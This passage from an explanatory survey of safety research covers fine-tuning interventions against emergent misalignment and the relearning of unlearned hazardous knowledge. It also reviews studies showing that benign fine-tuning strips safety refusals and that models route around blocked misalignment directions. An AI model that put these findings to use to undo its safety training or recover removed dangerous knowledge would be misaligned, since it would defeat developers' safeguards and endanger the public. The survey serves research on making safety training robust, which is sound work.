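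When the developer lifts the ablation, the component returns, along with whatever the original model used it for. It may have shifted a little as other weights changed, but training did not directly push it to become stronger. If the model learned the narrow task during the ablation without relying on the persona, it should keep the skill and not show the general bad behaviour.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, list results for a 32-billion-weight programming model fine-tuned on insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and to 2.4% with directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations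 down into many simpler features. With CAFT, the model also learned its intended task less well, succeeding at writing insecure code 85% to 87% of the time, compared with 94% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The side effects can be much worse. Nadaf removed a group of persona directions while fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn to give bad advice on the topic it was trained on. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one topic may already be part of the persona. Removing the same directions only after ordinary fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

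CAFT has been less effective at removing the constant bias that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ablated five directions at the middle layer throughout training, but the bias fell only modestly and remained substantial in every model.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering, which comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, does the opposite of ablation. It adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. A persona vector is the model's average activation on responses that show a trait, such as malice, minus its average on responses that show the reverse. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding this vector "relieves the model of the need to shift along that direction".

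A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Let a be the component along the persona vector that the model itself produces, s the amount that the developer adds, and c the total that best fits the training data. Suppose the loss is

L = ½(a + s − c)².

Gradient descent then moves a towards c − s, and this value remains when the developer stops adding s. If a starts at 0 and c is 3, the outcomes are as follows.

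| Intervention during training | Final value of a | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate the component | 0 | 4.5 |
| Add 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 | 0 |

Ablating the component and adding 3 both leave a at 0, but ablation leaves a loss of 4.5, which gradient descent can still reduce by changing the model in other ways. Adding 3 removes the error, so training on this part of the data no longer changes the model. A real model has many directions, and the best-fitting amount varies from token to token, so the calculation is only a guide.

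Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on malicious responses. They added the persona vector at layer 20 for every token. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for malice from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without steering, 33.3 with twice the vector, and 2.8 with nine times the vector.

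Their measurements resemble the row of the table in which the developer adds 5. At the start of training, the gradient pushed the malicious component up without steering but down when they added twice the vector. By the end of training, the component was smaller than in the original model with steering and larger without it. The loss was lowest when they added 0.75 times the vector, so twice the vector was more than the amount that best fit the data.

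Steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues trained an already malicious model on more malicious data, steering lowered its malice score by 61 points relative to ordinary training. Inoculation prompting, which adds prompts asking for the bad behaviour during training and removes them later, lowered the score by less than one point with the same data. Neither method was always better at preventing a new trait. On a Llama model, inoculation prompting held the malice score to 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering.

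Steering also interfered with harmless learning. When the malicious responses were all in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, but the model trained with twice the vector did so only about half the time. Stronger steering blocked more of both the malice and the capitals. Steering had little effect on some traits, such as hallucination (making things up), where it lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

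The last row of the table also has a real counterpart. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, subtracted a misaligned persona direction while fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-weight model, and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-weight one. Subtracting random directions of the same size did not raise misalignment. Subtracting the persona direction left the model's activations further short of those that fitted the data, and training apparently made up the difference. The extra misalignment remained after the subtraction stopped.

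Removing a direction from the gradient alone appears to be much less effective than removing it from the activations. Grant and colleagues did this at every layer, without steering, and the malice score after one epoch was 89.6 instead of 90.0. In Nadaf's experiment, 26.6% of answers were misaligned instead of 26.7%. One possible reason is that the direction remains in the residual stream, so later layers can learn to respond to it more strongly even if earlier layers can't learn to increase it. The model may also learn the trait through other directions.

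### Routes around the blocked direction

Longer training gives gradient descent more time to find such alternatives. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to identify 20 features that could both cause and reduce misalignment, at layer 20 of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Instead of ablating these features, they added a penalty to the loss whenever fine-tuning moved one of them in the misaligned direction relative to the original model.

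After one epoch, the penalty had reduced misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad training data, and the model had learned its narrow task almost as well as before. But with more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated where in the network the misalignment had returned. It still returned when they froze the layers after layer 20, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the model's layer 20 activations with the original model's as each token was generated. The signal was therefore already present by layer 20, even though the penalty was holding back the 20 features. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment. When they penalised both sets from the start, misalignment stayed lower over several epochs.

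This is stronger evidence of compensation than the pruning experiment, because the general misalignment came back even though the training data contained only the narrow task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return when they blocked a gradient direction they had found from labelled examples. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had more success by choosing the blocked directions differently. They first fine-tuned the model without protection and found the largest pattern of change in each weight matrix. They then trained again from the original model, removing those patterns from every gradient. Misalignment stayed at zero after three epochs, and the model performed the narrow task 92% of the time. The researchers prove that this method isolates the unwanted trait if the trait produces a consistent and dominant change while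 the intended task involves many different ones. The method may fail when those conditions don't hold.

A network may still represent a concept even when the concept's direction appears to be empty. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes image models trained to identify bird types from photographs in which the background always matched the type. Projecting the background's direction out of the activations could leave information about the background in how the activations varied together. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations, would miss it, but a quadratic probe, which also uses their products, could recover it. Fel and colleagues call such effects "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation", which would suggest an intent to conceal.

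## Relearning knowledge that was unlearned

After unlearning, a model's weights may still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. To find out how much of this knowledge remains, researchers train the model further and test how much of it returns.

### Two unlearning algorithms

Gradient difference trains the model on the forget set and the retain set together. It applies gradient descent to the loss

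L = −L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the usual next-token losses on the two sets, and α sets how much the retain set counts. Because of the minus sign, each step makes the forget-set text less likely, while the second term helps preserve accuracy on the retain set. If α is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent.

If a model gives an answer probability p, the loss on that answer is −log p. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that the highest possible loss is also the wrong target. They found that a Llama-2-7B model trained without the forget set gave widely varying probabilities to the missing answers, because the remaining data make some answers easier to guess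 than others. In one of their examples, a collapsed model that only repeated the word "keen" did better, judged by low likelihood, than the model trained without the data, which gave a fluent wrong answer.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes activations instead of answers. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Let h(t) be the model's activations for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the original model's activations at the same place. RMU minimises

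L = Σ_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to push activations along it. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, the first term pushes the activations of every forget-set token towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps those of retain-set tokens near their original values. When the model is asked a dangerous question, its later layers then receive noise instead of the information they need.

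### Blocking access without removing knowledge

Neither loss measures what the weights store. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact, or by damaging what the model has learned about the word "capital" or about answers following "is". The gradient difference loss falls in all three cases.

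RMU's loss depends only on the layers up to a chosen layer, so training leaves the later layers unchanged. Any knowledge in those later layers is still there, and the model could use it again as soon as the earlier layers supply normal activations.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for signs that six unlearning methods, including RMU, block access to knowledge. They measured how much a model's answer depended on each word of a question by deleting that word and recording how much less likely the answer became. On questions about recent news, the unlearned models depended on the same keywords as the originals in 70% of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of the cases where they didn't. On WMDP the difference was much smaller, 24% against 18%.

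This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model that had really lost a fact might also base its wrong answer on different words. Zhang and colleagues provided more direct evidence by recovering much of the knowledge through prompting alone, though *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that further training is a considerably harsher test.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would mean to remove a fact, then test for it. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

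I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the organisation might have begun in 1948 in one world and 1949 in another, with a developer in each world training a model and then making it unlearn the year. If the mutual information is zero, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data. It may also be stricter than safety requires, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, since making dangerous knowledge hard enough to reach might suffice.

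Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They choose a set of independent facts, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They retrain the unlearned model on T alone and score it on V. If learning T doesn't help with V, the retrained model can only do well on V by using information that was already in its weights. The test works when unlearning has suppressed all the facts in a similar way, so that undoing the suppression for T also undoes it for V.

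The facts have to be independent because a model might otherwise work out V from T. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a fictional Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Anyone who knows that Xavier Ross is both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father can deduce that Wyatt is her child. If those two facts were in T, a correct answer about Camila's child would not show whether the unlearned fact was still in the model. Deeb and Roger therefore cut 3,260 WMDP questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill.

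Earlier studies often measured recovery time, the number of training updates needed to restore the removed knowledge. They usually retrained on the deleted facts, which teaches those facts again. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline, so it is hard to say how fast recovery must be to count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

Their own measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T.

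Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after retraining on T. The unlearned model scores 30% on V, and retraining on T raises its score to 63%. The recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%. Both scores in this ratio come from retrained models, so any benefit from practising the question format applies to both.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36% (25 ÷ 70). Zero is therefore not a realistic target. If recovery is measured from the guessing level instead, the unlearned model in the example has regained 38 of the original model's 45 points, or 84%.

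### What the test found

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They compared gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on randomly chosen wrong answers. The facts came from WMDP, MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions), and a set of twentieth-century events and their dates. For each source, T had 628 items and V had 157. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that the result would not depend on a single format.

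The study included only unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 5% or less. Gradient difference and RMU greatly reduced accuracy on the forget set, and the wrong-answer method reduced it somewhat. But for knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

More aggressive unlearning did not prevent relearning. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining still restored much of the knowledge in the forget set. They also retrained an unlearned model released by RMU's developers and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

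To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they built a model in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They taught the model made-up birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

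The test is much better at showing that knowledge remains than at showing that it is gone. For example, if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might do nothing for V even though V was still in the weights. The test also uses separate facts, and Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as programming would be hard to divide into independent halves, so developers can't use the 88% figure to predict how readily a removed skill would return.

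### Facts added by fine-tuning

Some unlearning methods were more effective on facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger generated random names with random birth years, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied unlearning to remove them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

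That is close to what a model without the knowledge would achieve, since a model never trained on V reached at most 31% after retraining on T. If the original model scored near 100%, 31% would be the recovery rate for complete removal.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which unlearning can reverse more easily than the effects of pretraining. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result was sensitive to its details. Retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version of the set, in which a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays. Their finding is still a reason for caution about unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, since a method could pass one and still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

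### Benign relearning

In the T and V test, the retraining data come from the forget set, but forgotten material can also return after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. This is called benign relearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on general information about the Harry Potter books led it to reproduce memorised passages word for word.

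Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, a benchmark for unlearning, tested whether the topic of the retraining data matters. They retrained unlearned models on closely related text, more distantly related text, and Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. None of it contained answers to the test questions. They then measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared in the retrained model's answer. The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that both answers share in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. After gradient ascent, the scores were as follows:

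| Forgotten material | Before retraining | Closely related text | More distant text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new data are closer in topic to the forgotten material. The first two rows support this, but the third does not fit well. In that row, the closely related text (about films and celebrities) and the more distant text (about car brands) worked almost equally well. With another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, the text about cars worked slightly better.

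Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, identify a flaw in the comparison. The retraining sets differed in size, and BLUR used each for a fixed number of passes, so models trained on larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as text about the character.

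Researchers have proposed that when a model relearns unlearned knowledge, the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their topic. To test this, they used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made a model unlearn ten of the authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, so it matched the target questions in form but not in subject.

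The questions with the same form restored the forgotten names more effectively than the questions about the same authors under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the former brought names back within a few updates and the latter brought back none, even though the latter often contained the names that the model had to produce. When the researchers gave both retraining sets to a control model that had never trained on the ten authors, it never produced a target name.

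An answer in TOFU typically has a fixed opening, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. The researchers tracked the loss on these two parts separately and found that gradient ascent raised it much more on the opening than on the name. Their explanation is that fine-tuning on other answers with the same opening makes the opening likely again, and the name can then follow.

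If this is right, developers should vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had another language model rephrase the target questions in many ways before unlearning. The losses on the opening and on the name then rose in balance, and after 50 steps of unlearning, the same-form questions no longer restored any names. Unlearning also needed fewer steps and did less damage to answers about other authors.

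### Why harmless data can restore knowledge

The gradient descent formula shows how topic and form could both matter. One step on a new text r moves the weights by −η∇L_r, where ∇L_r collects the slopes of the loss for all the weights. The loss on a forgotten text v then changes by approximately

ΔL_v ≈ −η (∇L_r · ∇L_v).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step on r also makes v more likely. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured this alignment in TOFU and found it much stronger for the questions with the same form. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) develops a theory of benign relearning from a similar coupling between texts, but its assumptions hold for knowledge added by fine-tuning, not knowledge from pretraining.

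The dispute is about which texts have aligned gradients, and the answer may depend on what the model has unlearned. TOFU's repetitive questions make form unusually important, and its facts come from fine-tuning. The evidence that form matters is weaker in the BLUR datasets. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the similarity of sentences by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another, scaled so that 1 means identical. For Harry Potter, the three retraining sets scored between 0.177 and 0.189 against the target questions. These scores are consistent with the sets' similar performance, but they are too close together to test whether form explains it.

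Sondej and Yang offer a broader account, in which unlearning damages representations that many facts share. They calculated that an update to unlearn Paris as the capital of France would also unlearn Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. In their account, later training repairs the shared representations because the new data also use them, and this restores the forgotten fact. Any data that rely on the damaged representations could therefore restore the fact, whether they resemble it in topic, form or something else.

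### Cases of incomplete recovery

Retraining does not always restore a model fully. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted a model that could play a beginner in programming lessons. They made Mistral-7B unlearn up to 903 multiple-choice questions about Python and tested it on 730 other questions about the same concepts. The model scored about 85% before unlearning, about 75% after the lightest unlearning and less than 50% after the heaviest.

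The researchers then retrained each model on the questions it had unlearned. Accuracy rose every time but remained below the original level, and the gap was wider after heavier unlearning. The missing knowledge may still have been in the model. The unlearning method trained the model towards plausible wrong answers, so retraining had to overcome new errors as well as restore old knowledge. Longer or different retraining might also have recovered more.

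Sondej and Yang provide stronger evidence, because they used Deeb and Roger's split between retraining and test facts. They first examined 50 unlearning runs and found that unlearning generally lasted if it took place before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, while later unlearning was usually reversible. None of the conventional methods they tested lowered accuracy on the forget set by more than about one percentage point before the retain loss had risen that much.

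Their CIR method is meant to unlearn more before doing this damage. It finds the directions that activations and gradients share across many texts and removes them before calculating each update. What remains should be specific to the facts in the forget set. Sondej and Yang applied CIR to hazardous facts in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs, and tested it on the rest. The lasting drop in accuracy was more than 30 times as large as with the best earlier method they tried. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the earlier method's lasting drop must have been about three points or less, which makes the ratio less dramatic than it sounds.

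Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same model and the same kind of split in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, but they report the accuracies themselves. The table shows results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions and for MMLU, which measures general knowledge. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's training loss, which pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | MMLU |
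|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | not reported | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and minor-component unlearning | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

With RMU or MLP breaking alone, accuracy returned almost to its original level after retraining, much as Deeb and Roger would expect. The combination in the last row held accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 31.6%, not far above guessing, with hardly any loss of general knowledge. It held accuracy to 26.4% for biology and 30.9% for historical dates. An exact recovery rate would require the original model's score after retraining. Dividing by its score before retraining instead gives about 95% for RMU and 55% for the combination on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 43%.

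Minor-component unlearning is Xiao and colleagues' own addition. They applied principal component analysis to the activations and observed that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, which account for most of the variance. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the share of a change that n updates reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−kσ²n),

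where σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction and k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5% along the second. The method therefore removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which shifts the change to directions that recover slowly.

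To check this explanation, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so the choice of directions seems to matter. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes as training against the worst small change to the weights, but it helped only inconsistently.

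According to the formula, recovery along the minor directions is slow but still approaches 100% with enough updates. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the gradients along these directions largely cancel out across examples, which would prevent full recovery no matter how long retraining lasts.

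## How fine-tuned behaviour and edited facts revert

Fine-tuning and editing often add something to a model, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests or a corrected fact, whereas unlearning takes something away. If later training wears away the addition, the old behaviour may return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and argue that a fine-tuned model reverts towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data.

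### Elasticity

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. If the model gives a token probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. A dataset's compression rate γ is its compressed length divided by its original length. Ji and colleagues define the normalised compression rate as

γ̂ = log M − γ,

where M is the number of distinct texts in the dataset, cut off at a length that depends on the model's size.

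Theorem 3.2 of their paper involves three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining, a smaller one, D₂, for fine-tuning, and a still smaller one, D₃, that arrives later. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. For very large k and very small l, the theorem states that

dγ̂₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ̂₁/dl), with both rates positive.

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. In words, as the new dataset grows, the model loses what it learned from the smaller dataset about k times as fast as what it learned from the larger one.

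Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 100 million, so that k is 10,000. If further training raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.00001 bits per token, it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data by about 0.1 bits per token, ignoring the constant. A 100-token passage of pretraining text would be almost as likely as before, but a 100-token answer from the fine-tuning data would be about 1,000 times less likely. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

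The theorem makes strong assumptions: the datasets are independent, the probabilities of their texts follow Pareto distributions (a few texts are very common and most are rare) with identical parameters, and the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, a developer trains on them one after another, so the gradient during the last stage depends only on the new data and the current weights. The size of the pretraining dataset can matter only through its effect on those weights, and the theorem doesn't describe that effect.

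The mathematics also has problems. By the formula, a higher normalised rate means better compression, but Ji and colleagues describe a lower one as better, and their conclusion relies on this. Their proof also drops a term that is at least as large as the result it keeps. With that term restored, the two rates still differ by a factor of k but have opposite signs, so the larger dataset becomes harder to compress and the smaller one slightly easier. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuned behaviour is lost first, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

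To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three stages, saving a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the difference was only 0.0002. The loss might also have been lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

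Another experiment tested for "rebound" by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but they lost this positivity faster and ended up more negative. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones dropped faster at first and then levelled off more. Copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining showed the same trend.

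These results are consistent with elasticity but don't show that it is the cause. The second round of training directly opposed the first, whereas the theorem assumes that the new data are unrelated to the old. The second dataset was also sometimes larger than the first. Larger and longer-trained models may learn faster from a few examples, whatever behaviour those examples teach.

### The wrapper account

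A different explanation is that fine-tuning changes very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, propose that it usually leaves a pretrained capability intact and adds a thin transformation, or "wrapper", on top. If the original capability computes f(x) and the wrapper is g, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), and removing g would bring f back.

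Researchers tested whether fine-tuning leaves an old capability in place and adds a wrapper on top of it, using small transformers trained to count letters in a string. In pretraining, a model mostly counted the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could solve this new task by counting a and adding one, in which case the addition would be the wrapper. When they pruned the 5 to 15 neurons that most hindered the old task, the model could count a again and became worse at counting b.

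Jain and colleagues also retrained such models on their original task, counting the letter a, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. The models recovered this ability after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count only b from the start needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of practice with both letters.

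A more realistic test used language models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Their most effective removal method left twists in 12% of stories, the same proportion as in a model never trained on stories with twists. The table compares how quickly twists appeared in the two models' stories when the removal used the higher of two learning rates.

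| Training steps | Twists removed by fine-tuning | No twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model's early lead suggests that it still had some of the capability. But the other model learned the skill from scratch within 3,000 steps, so deeper removal would not have delayed the return of such an easily learned skill by much.

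Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper. In one version of the counting task, the model's attention moved from the old letter to the new one when the learning rate was high enough and the data didn't let the model use the old capability as a shortcut. How deeply fine-tuning changes a model therefore depends partly on the developer's choices.

### Safety training after ordinary fine-tuning

If safety training is a wrapper, a customer who fine-tunes a model for harmless reasons could remove it by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 benign examples. The models had complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but after fine-tuning the worst-affected model complied with 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a comparable test. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks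 Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take audio input are also vulnerable.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues compared the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection, and found that all three damaged safety to a similar degree. Screening out conflicting examples would therefore not have prevented the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights.

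Guo and colleagues tested whether the models still recognised harmful requests by converting the residual stream after each layer into token scores. They compared the highest score among words that begin a refusal with the highest among words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal score was higher in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. Swapping activations between the two models showed that the final layer had the most influence on which score was higher.

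A few safety examples restored refusals, which also suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues add that starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved harmful compliance without any training. This is weaker evidence because the phrase supplies the start of the refusal, which the model had failed to produce itself.

### How long edited facts survive

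Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also undo edits to individual facts, which are much smaller changes than safety training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this by changing 50 facts in Llama 3 8B one at a time and then fine-tuning the model to follow instructions. They removed any training text that shared keywords with the facts. All the edits worked at first. After fine-tuning, 37% of the edits made with ROME survived, compared with 63% of those made by ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes, had the highest survival rate, at 82%.

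The model also gave the right answer for about 82% of a set of unedited facts, but Wen and Zhang note that the other 18% were lost during the editing and that later fine-tuning barely affected the unedited facts. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show that MALMEN's edits are as durable as pretrained knowledge.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of 254 combinations of model, editing method and fine-tuning method. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use, and MEND, like MALMEN, relies on a second network. DoRA is a variant of the lightweight fine-tuning method LoRA.

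| Editing method | Model | Before fine-tuning | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 68.3% | 49.8% | not reported |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 66.6% | 48.9% | not reported |

For every editing method, the share of edits that survive fine-tuning varies. Full fine-tuning left AlphaEdit's changes to GPT-J almost untouched but destroyed most of those in GPT-2 XL. In one case the success rate rose after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to edits that had been interfering with each other, so that when fine-tuning erased one, another began to work. Edits to common words such as "English" or "piano" tended to last longer than edits to rare ones.

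Edits may survive fine-tuning better if the edited layer is not updated. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th. The edits survived about as well as pretrained facts. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the unedited layers of Llama 2 erased more edits than fine-tuning every layer. However, the success rates they give for fine-tuning every layer match those they list elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, not Llama 2, so the reported difference may be an error.

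### Recovering capabilities damaged by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the developer wanted to keep, in which case reversion is welcome. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair such damage without any training. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and break each matrix of differences into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. They assume that a few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are mostly noise from training, so they add only the strong patterns back to the original weights.

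For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 12, 5, 1.1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the median would be 1, so the method would keep only the first two patterns.

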